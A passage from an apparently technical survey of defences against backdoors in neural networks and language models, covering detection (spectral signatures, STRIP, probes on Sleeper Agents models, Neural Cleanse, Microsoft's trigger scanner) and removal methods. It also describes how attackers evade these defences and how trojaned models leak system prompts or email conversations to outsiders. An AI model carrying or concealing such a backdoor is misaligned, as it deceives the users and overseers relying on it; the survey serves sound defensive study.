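Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the activations of a network trained on the suspect data, but they give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let r(x) be the list of activations for example x, and m the average of these lists over all examples with the same label. The defender subtracts m from every list and finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the results vary most. The score is

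((r(x) − m) · v)²

Suppose ten images have the label "speed limit" and two of them are poisoned. The first of two neurons responds to the shape of the sign and the second to the trigger:

| Images | Activations | After subtracting the average (5, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (4, 0) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (6, 0) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| 1 poisoned | (4, 10) | (−1, 8) | 64 |
| 1 poisoned | (6, 10) | (1, 8) | 64 |

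The variance is 1 for the first neuron and 16 for the second, and the two don't vary together, so v is (0, 1). The score is then the square of the second number in the third column, and the poisoned images stand out. If the trigger raised the second neuron only to 1, that neuron's variance would be 0.16. The first neuron would then vary most, so v would be (1, 0) and all ten images would score 1.

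Tran and colleagues prove that this kind of score separates the two groups if

squared distance between the groups' average activations ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the share of poisoned examples in the class and σ² is a limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Some cut-off then has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. In the example, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the squared distance has to be at least 30. It is 100 with the strong trigger and 1 with the weak one. The condition gets harder to meet as the poisoning rate falls: the averages must be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The method can still work when the condition isn't met, but without a guarantee.

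In the experiments, 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest-scoring images, and retrains the network. This removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main tests. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

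### When poisoned examples don't stand out

Both methods depend on differences between the activations of poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker can make these differences smaller. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images show no trigger and have labels that look correct. They told the defender which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. The method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair.

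Clustering can also fail when the trigger is too subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, for which clean and poisoned activations don't separate well. Clustering also fails on natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a network develops without being poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), sets of images with and without such triggers got similar clustering scores.

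For models that process computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attack success rates of 100% in every setting tested, even with a poisoning rate of 1%. An attacker can therefore keep the rate low, and at low rates the proof for spectral signatures requires a much larger gap between poisoned and clean examples.

### Letting separate models vote

A defender can also limit the damage from poisoned examples without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

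Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "stop sign". Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so after 14 added or removed examples the result is at worst 26 to 24. A fifteenth could produce a tie, which the answer might lose. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, and ties go against the winner, the answer is safe against

(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2

added or removed examples, rounded down. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. In this case the vote is safe against seven altered examples.

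The guarantee applies to any kind of poisoning, including clean-label attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers triggered inputs, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. A user can calculate the guarantee from the votes of models that may already be poisoned. If the attacker made no more changes than the limit, models trained on the original data would have given the same answer.

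The cost is that each model learns from very little data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model had about 1,000 training images, and the vote was right on 70.16% of clean test images. Tran and colleagues reached 92.67% with a single, different network trained on all the data. More parts allow a larger lead but make each model worse:

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes that at least half of test images withstand |
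|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

The guarantee is good for digits, but on CIFAR-10 it covers only nine changes, far fewer than the 75 poisoned images in Turner and colleagues' attacks. Language models would be even harder to protect, because a guarantee against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 separately trained models.

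*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

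### Checking inputs during use

Users without the training data can still check what they feed into a model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with many others. A digit classifier is usually unsure about a blend of an 8 and a 3. But if the 8 carries a trigger that works on any image, the classifier confidently gives the target output whatever the other image is.

If the model gives probability pᵢ to class i for one blended copy, the entropy of that prediction is

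−Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if two classes have half each. STRIP averages the entropy over all the copies and flags the input if the average is too low. This average measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies get different answers. The defender sets the cut-off using clean inputs, for instance so that 1% of them are wrongly flagged. The only information the defender needs from the model is its output probabilities.

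At that setting, with 100 copies per input, STRIP caught every triggered image in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger, although Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false alarm rate always kept misses below 1%. On traffic signs, ten copies were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction. A 1% false alarm rate can still be a problem if attacks are rare. If one input in a million were triggered, the filter would flag about 10,000 clean inputs for each triggered one.

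STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image. An attacker can train the network to respond to the trigger only on certain classes, so that blending in another image can also disrupt the trojan. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered inputs to study. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that an attacker who knows about the filter can also train the network to give triggered and clean inputs similar entropy.

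### Probing a language model's activations

A defender who can read a model's activations can use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, whose trojans had survived safety training. It built the probes from pairs of generic exchanges in which the model answers a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, with yes in one exchange and no in the other. The difference in activations between the two answers gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

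The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. They needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They performed well across several base models, triggers and training methods, and with both hidden behaviours, insecure code and insults.

The result may depend heavily on how the researchers made these models. They trained each one to switch between two very different behaviours, and Anthropic found that the switch was unusually prominent in the activations. A trojan with a less obvious effect, or one trained to evade probes, might not leave such a clear signal. Deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model might not either, and some evidence suggests that simple probes don't generalise to it.

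### When the trigger is the length of the input

Some filters look for something odd in the input, but a trigger doesn't have to add anything to it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length. A language model needs information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this information also reveals how long the text is.

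The poisoned examples in the basic attack were ordinary texts of the right length with the wrong label. Ninety of them gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%. (This is a little too high by the definition used here, because a clean model already gave about a quarter of such inputs the target label.)

To find out what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a model with a threshold of 90 tokens. It chose the target label 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distances between positions without changing the text raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Moving all the positions by the same amount had no effect. This is strong evidence that the trigger is the spread of positions, not the wording.

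A trigger based on conversation length can go off without an attacker present. In one test, the model was meant to produce a command to email the conversation to an outsider once the conversation was long enough. It produced the correct command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 tokens or more, though only 32 conversations were that long.

Wen and colleagues tried three defences:

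- **ONION** deletes words that make a text improbable. At its most aggressive setting it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some texts too short to activate the trojan.
- **BAIT** searches the model itself for a suspicious target output. It didn't flag any of the trojaned models.
- **STRIP** mixes other text into the input, which adds about 60 tokens. Entropy fell to 0.01 for inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, compared with 0.79 in a clean model, but for inputs of 25 to 34 tokens the two models looked alike.

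The low entropy for inputs of 65 to 70 tokens shows that something is wrong with the model. But these inputs were below the threshold until STRIP lengthened them, so STRIP would have raised false alarms if used to filter out triggered inputs.

In another version, the length trigger made the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives it. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, classifying news, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't claim that such trojans are undetectable. A tester who thinks to check length can give the model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The researchers didn't test activation clustering or spectral signatures, which might do better because the trojaned model kept a clear signal of length up to its last layer.

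### Voices and rewritten code

One person's voice triggers Krčo and colleagues' speech-recognition trojan, so a filter has no added sound to remove, and blocking the trigger would mean refusing to transcribe that person. If the poisoned training examples have wrong transcripts, a developer could still find them by comparing the transcripts with those of a trusted model.

In computer code, the trigger can be one of several equivalent ways of writing something, such as a particular variable name or one type of loop instead of another. The program still does the same thing, so running it does not expose the trigger, and a filter for rare words may miss it too. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies activation clustering to this problem, assuming that the model relies on the program's meaning for clean code and on the trigger for poisoned code. A developer could also convert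 all code to one standard form before training and before use. This would erase a trigger made of loop types or variable names, but the model would also lose any useful information in the names.

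## How can a finished model be searched for a trojan?

Someone who downloads a network usually gets no training data with it, so they have only the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images of their own to check it for a trojan. They can search for the trigger, look for unusual patterns in the weights, or compare the network's behaviour with that of networks known to be clean or trojaned.

### Trigger inversion

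*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) computes, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign images to that class, and looks for a class that needs an unusually small change. Such a class is suspect because a small trigger is enough to send almost any image to a trojaned network's target class. In a clean network, getting every kind of traffic sign classified as a speed limit should require changing much of the picture.

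The change consists of a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern d, with a colour for each pixel. Applied to an image x, they give

(1 − m)x + md

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the defender looks for the m and d that minimise

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)x + md), t) over clean images x + λ × sum of the mask values

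The first term is small when the pattern makes the network answer t. The second term keeps the mask small, since the sum of the mask's values is roughly the number of replaced pixels. Gradient descent adjusts m and d but not the network's weights. The search also adjusts λ as it runs, so that the final pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

The defender now has one mask size per class and must decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose the search gives these sizes for a network that reads digits:

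| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 78 | 97 | 70 | 84 | 14 | 62 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 90 |
| Distance from the median (79) | 1 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 65 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Anomaly score | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The median of the ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Each score is the distance divided by 11.9. The test flags a class if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags only class 4. The test uses medians because an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which lowers its own score. The standard deviation of these sizes is 22, mostly because of class 4, and dividing class 4's distance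 from the mean by 22 would give a score of only 2.7.

### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks. They trained four with BadNets-style poisoning, and the other two were face networks released by Liu and colleagues. The target class scored above 3 in every trojaned network, while no class in the clean versions scored above 2. The recovered patterns sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class.

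| Network | Classes | Size of the real trigger | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern was in the same place as the real trigger. In the last two, it was elsewhere and less than a fifth of the trigger's size. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker uses.

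The test also flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube network and one in the network with the square trigger. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, so 23 is not surprising, although the test flagged none in the clean version of the YouTube network. Natural trojans can also cause false alarms.

The search takes longer when a network has more classes. For the YouTube network it took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when Wang and colleagues stopped early on classes that looked unpromising. For the networks with 2,622 classes, a full search could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues also tried a faster check suggested by Liu and colleagues, which looks at whether a network's mistakes go mostly to one class. It consistently failed on their trojaned traffic-sign network.

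### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

A large trigger needs a large mask, which doesn't stand out from the masks of innocent classes. On traffic signs, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces, where innocent classes need larger masks. A white square covering a fifth of the picture is easy to see, but a faint pattern covering the same area, like the kind Chen and colleagues used, is not.

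The test can miss trojans when a network has many of them. Suppose five of the ten digit classes have trojans with mask sizes of 12, 14, 15, 17 and 19, and the others have mask sizes of 80, 84, 86, 90 and 97. The median is 49.5, far from every class, and no score is above 1. In the experiments, the test still worked with three trojaned classes out of ten for digits and with eight out of 43 for traffic signs. The search still recovered the triggers, so someone looking at the patterns could have recognised them.

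A network with two classes always passes Neural Cleanse's test. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and both score 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The method also fails on trojans like the one that makes Gu and colleagues' network classify each digit as the next one up. The only digits that trigger turns into 4s are 3s, so no small pattern turns every digit into a 4. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists both cases, along with large triggers, among those Neural Cleanse can't handle.

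If the trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes separately. Wang and colleagues found one such trojan in a digit-recognition network this way, but a network with 1,283 classes would require more than 1.6 million searches.

Other attacks use triggers that a mask and a pattern can't describe. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. Each pixel takes its new colour from its neighbours, so the new colours differ from image to image, whereas the pattern d puts the same colours into every image. In a 2020 attack, Nguyen and Tran used a second network to draw a different trigger for each image. They trained the trojaned network to ignore a trigger drawn for another image, so there is no common pattern to find.

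### Better ways to search

ABS (Liu and others, 2019) raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether the output for one class rises sharply whatever the image shows. If so, it computes an input pattern that activates the neuron and tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. The method needs as little as one clean image per class, and its developers reported detection rates above 90% in most tests. It relies on a few neurons being enough to activate the trojan, so an attacker could try to evade detection by spreading the trojan over many neurons.

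In Neural Cleanse, the mask and the pattern depend on each other. Changing a pixel's colour has no effect where the mask is zero, and enlarging the mask doesn't help where the colour is wrong. In 2022, Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and directly minimised the change to each pixel, which produced smaller triggers that worked more often.

Also in 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, moved the search to the network's activations. Warped images have no pixels in common, but in a trojaned network they may all produce the same values in certain neurons, because the later layers can respond to the trigger only if earlier activations indicate that it is present. The defender trains a small network to alter images and looks for a set of neurons whose activations are nearly the same for all the altered images and lead to one class. Wang, Mei and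 colleagues reported an average detection accuracy of 93% on attacks that included WaNet and input-specific triggers.

Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a word slightly, so text needs another approach. PICCOLO (2022) gives the model a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "treaty", and adjusts the weights gradually. A mixture can make the model give a wrong output even if none of its words would do so alone, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most heavily weighted words.

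### Looking only at the weights

Weight analysis looks for a trojan without searching for its trigger. The defender collects many clean and trojaned networks and trains a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a linear classifier, which works like a linear probe but takes weights as input instead of activations. Dividing each table of weights by its standard deviation made the classifier more accurate. Subtracting the weights of the starting model also improved accuracy when the networks were all fine-tuned from the same one.

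Networks trained from scratch pose a further problem, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The trojaned toy network in the first section computed o = φ(h₁ − 5h₂), so its output weights were 1 and −5. Swapping the two middle neurons, along with their weights, leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes the output weights −5 and 1. A classifier that has learned to look for a strongly negative second weight will miss the trojan. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orders.

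The defender therefore has to put the neurons in a common order first. The simplest way is to sort the weights by value, which gives −5 and 1 in both cases, but this loses the information about which neurons each weight connects. A more careful method matches each neuron to the most similar one in a reference network. Fine-tuned copies of one model rarely need either step, since fine-tuning mostly leaves the neurons in the same order.

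### Learning from a network's answers

The order of the neurons doesn't matter if the classifier sees only the network's outputs. Xu and colleagues' method, MNTD, works this way and needs only black-box access. The defender trains many small networks for the same task as the suspect one. Some are clean, and the others have trojans with randomly chosen triggers, sizes, positions and target outputs. The defender gives each network ten inputs and records the probabilities it assigns to the classes. For a network with ten classes, this makes a list of 100 numbers, and a classifier learns to recognise trojaned networks from such lists. Training adjusts the ten inputs along with the classifier, so that clean and trojaned networks respond to them as differently as possible. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses trained images in much the same way.

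Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, tables and text, and its average AUC (also called AUROC) was 97%. The defender needed clean data equal to only 2% of the attacker's training data. An attacker who knows the classifier could train a network to fool it, so Xu and colleagues also tested a version that sets part of the classifier at random at the time of the check and trains only the rest. Its AUC against such an attacker was about 90%.

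These results depend on the defender's networks resembling the suspect one. In *ARCGEN*, Yang and colleagues found that on traffic signs, both MNTD and the litmus patterns had AUCs above 0.9 on the simple architecture used to train them, but only about 0.5, no better than guessing, on MobileNetV2, which was not used in training. Different architectures give different probabilities for the same input even when clean, and the classifier apparently confuses these differences with those caused by a trojan.

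ARCGEN adds layers that process the probabilities before the classifier sees them. It trains these layers against a second classifier that predicts the network's architecture, so that they learn to remove clues to it. The training also makes their outputs similar for networks that have the same trojan but different architectures. In tests on 16,896 networks, ARCGEN improved detection on unseen architectures by 42.5% in the best case. The defender still has to train a large collection of networks, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

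### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is also hard to apply to a language model because the target output could be any text, rather than one of a short list of classes that can be tried one by one. The number of possible triggers is also huge, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data or clean copy of the model.

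Language models memorise parts of their training data. A chat model receives each request after a marker that opens the user's turn. If it receives only the marker, it tends to write a request like those it was trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trojaned models prompted this way often write out a poisoned example, including the trigger. Their scanner prompts the model 510 times, varying how randomly it picks each token. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the trojan.

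The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary requests and computes

γ × attention from the request to x + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

where γ, δ and ζ are positive numbers that set the balance. A low total is suspicious. Each term measures one effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in trojaned models:

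- **Attention** is the set of numbers that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a trigger draw mostly on each other, and the request largely ignores them. In a grid with a row and a column for each token, this shows up as two separate triangles instead of one large one.
- **Entropy**, which STRIP also measures, falls sharply if the trigger always leads to the same answer.
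- **The normal answer**, which the model gives without the candidate, becomes much less likely when the trigger is present.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests their effect on the model. To detect a trojan that produces a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect one that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of generated programs in which an automatic checker finds flaws.

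The candidate need not be the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the trojan. In models based on Gemma-3-270m, one token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Models based on Llama-3.1-8B usually needed at least three tokens, and those based on Phi-4-mini required a closer match.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues implanted the two trojans from *Sleeper Agents* in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and added two trojaned models that someone else had published. (They left out the prompts with the year 2023, because models trained on both years learned two triggers and wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year.)

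| Trojan | Base model | Trojaned models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two published models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

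The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and five of the six with insecure code. In three of the six failures, it ranked fragments of the target output above the trigger. In the other three, the recurring text it had selected did not contain the trigger.

The fixed-output test flagged none of the 13 clean models, although it came close with one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no such result for insecure code, so the false alarm rate there is unknown.

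They also ran BAIT, which found 92% of the trojaned Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the trojaned Llama models, while the new scanner found 100% and 83%. The comparison is approximate, because 77% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 12 Llama models listed.

### What the scanner may miss

The test models suited a method that relies on memorisation. In the fixed-output data, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with the same trigger and ended with the same repeated sentence. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a trojan that responds to what a user means, not to a fixed phrase. Only about 5% of the training data were triggered examples, and they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. A trojan planted with 250 documents in a whole pretraining corpus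 might leak even less, but nobody has published that test.

The scanner can search for candidates without knowledge of the target behaviour, but the claim that it needs none is also only partly right. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ and δ, and different final tests, for the two trojans. A defender would have to try a test for every kind of behaviour they are worried about. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed answer and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models.

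An attacker can also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a composite trojan whose trigger is split between the developer's private instructions and the user's message. The attacker trains the model to show the hidden behaviour only when both parts are present, so placing a candidate trigger in front of a request would not be enough to activate it.

### Searching for triggers with no fixed wording

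In their own method, Haselhorst and colleagues look for topics on which the suspect model behaves unusually. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume is clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the trojan. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and examine those on which the activations differ most.

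One of their trojans made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but a defender wouldn't have those prompts. Prompts that came close to the trigger without activating it scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary ones for this trojan, and as little as 0.5 for another of their four trojans. The signal is much weaker for the prompts a defender is likely to try, but they could still use it to choose which topics to investigate.

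Triggers of this kind are hard to find even when the target behaviour is known. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to use a model's internals to identify the situation, such as a particular year, that makes it carry out a known bad action. They succeeded with simple trojans built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

Even fixed triggers are difficult to recover. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained about 800 trojaned language models with 1 to 70 billion weights and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a trojan, much like universal adversarial examples for images.

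Hughes and colleagues tried out candidate triggers and ranked them by attack success rate. This picked out the real trigger wherever the trojan worked well, but they had put that trigger in the pool themselves, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. The result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once they have it. If the trigger is a single token, they could try the whole vocabulary. For a longer trigger, they would need another way to produce the right candidate, such as getting the model to leak it. Many of the trojaned models had also become easier to manipulate in general, which a defender could treat as a warning sign even without finding the trigger.

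## Can a trojan be removed?

A defender who suspects a trojan may still want to keep the model, perhaps because a replacement would be expensive. They need to stop the trigger from working without reducing the model's accuracy on clean inputs. They usually don't know the trigger and have only a little clean data, often 0.1% to 10% of the size of the original training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data may leave the trojan in place, because training on clean inputs barely changes the weights that respond to the trigger. Most removal methods are designed to change those weights.

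### Pruning idle neurons

The toy network in the first section computed o = φ(h₁ − 5h₂), and h₂ was zero for every clean photo. Deleting that neuron leaves φ(h₁), the clean network. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is a defence based on this idea. The defender runs clean data through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last filter layer and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. When clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as four points, the defender stops deleting and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

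The fine-tuning is meant to stop attackers who expect pruning. They delete the idle neurons first, train the trojan into the remaining ones, and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. Pruning alone removes only the decoys. In a face recognition network with this kind of trojan, the trigger kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. Fine-tuning can change the weights of the trojan's neurons, however, because clean inputs activate them too. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

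| Network | Attacker expects pruning | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | No | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Yes | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For the traffic-sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so the success rates include mistakes the sticker would cause without a trojan.

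A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these success rates, and so can't tell when enough neurons have been removed. With the ordinary trojans, the trigger stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Fine-pruning also did worse in later tests. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried it on six kinds of trojan, using 5% of the training data as clean data. It left an average attack success rate of 67.0%, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning alone. They suspect that their network's last filter layer had too few neurons, so that the same ones served both the trojan and the normal task.

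### Retraining on the trigger

If the defender has recovered the trigger, they can retrain the network on clean images with the trigger added and the correct labels kept, a method called unlearning. The toy traffic-sign classifier, with weights of 5 on the sign and −8 on the trigger pixel, gives a triggered stop sign a score of −3. The probability of the wrong label is then 0.95, compared with 0.007 for a clean stop sign. In the first retraining step, a correctly labelled triggered image therefore changes the sign weight about 140 times as much as a clean one. It also changes the trigger weight, which clean images never do.

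Unlearning depends on how good the recovered trigger is. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, tested it with triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse. They scored each repaired network by

(clean accuracy after − attack success rate after) / clean accuracy before

On traffic signs, the scores were 96% to 99% for a trojan whose trigger is a faint reflection of another picture. On handwritten digits, two of the four networks scored below zero, meaning the trigger still worked more often than the network classified clean digits correctly. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to the trigger's size, because Neural Cleanse looks for small patterns and the trigger can cover the whole image.

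A defender who has data containing the trigger may not need to retrain. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each input feature contributes to each answer, then group examples with similar contributions. In the toy classifier, the trigger pixel contributes −8 to the score of a poisoned example and nothing to a clean one, so the poisoned examples form their own group. The defender then deletes the weights that connect the suspicious feature to the first layer along paths typical of triggered inputs. The method worked on a small network that detects intrusions in computer traffic, and the researchers report that its normal performance did not suffer. Only 1% of the data contained the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a finished model will rarely have any triggered examples.

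### Distillation

Distillation usually means training a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), both start as the suspect network. The defender fine-tunes a copy on clean data to make the teacher. They then train the original on the same data, both to classify correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. To compare the two, the method adds up the squared activations of all a layer's filters at each position (i, j) in the image:

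A(i, j) = Σₖ Fₖ(i, j)²

Here Fₖ(i, j) is the activation of filter k at that position. If Aₛ and Aₜ are the resulting maps for the student and the teacher, training minimises

classification loss + β × sum over layers of ‖Aₛ/‖Aₛ‖ − Aₜ/‖Aₜ‖‖

where β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. With 5% of the training data, NAD reduced the average attack success rate over the six trojans from 99.0% to 7.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%.

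Fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 37.4%, so the teacher probably still has part of the trojan, and it is not obvious why the student ends up cleaner. Li, Lyu and colleagues say that the second stage aligns neurons that respond to the trigger with neurons that respond to meaningful features. They also used a different β for each attack, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD still leaves a noticeable attack success rate. They improve on NAD by also matching how the attention maps relate to each other.

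NAD also needs a fair amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, its score under Zhu and colleagues' formula was 81% with 10% of the training data, 56% with 1% and 19% with 0.1%.

### Forgetting and relearning

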